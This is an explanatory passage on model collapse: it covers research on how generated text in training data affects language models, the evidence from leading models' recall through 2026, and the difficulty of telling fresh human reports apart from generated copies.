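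Keeping the original data may not prevent every kind of harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model's error can remain limited without continuing to fall. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions.

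By October 2026, chatbots had been adding text to the web for almost four years, and there was little sign of collapse in the leading models' knowledge. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's recall test, for example, rose during the year. But developers filter their data and change their models in many other ways, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of chatbot text. The test measures correct answers, so it could also miss a loss of variety in how models write.

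Old text protects facts about the Eiffel Tower well, because people wrote a great deal about it before chatbots existed, but it doesn't cover an event from last month. For that, developers need new reports from people who were there or who checked the records, and they have to tell these reports apart from generated copies. Some invented references get past journal editors, which suggests that this can be difficult even when there is a database to check.
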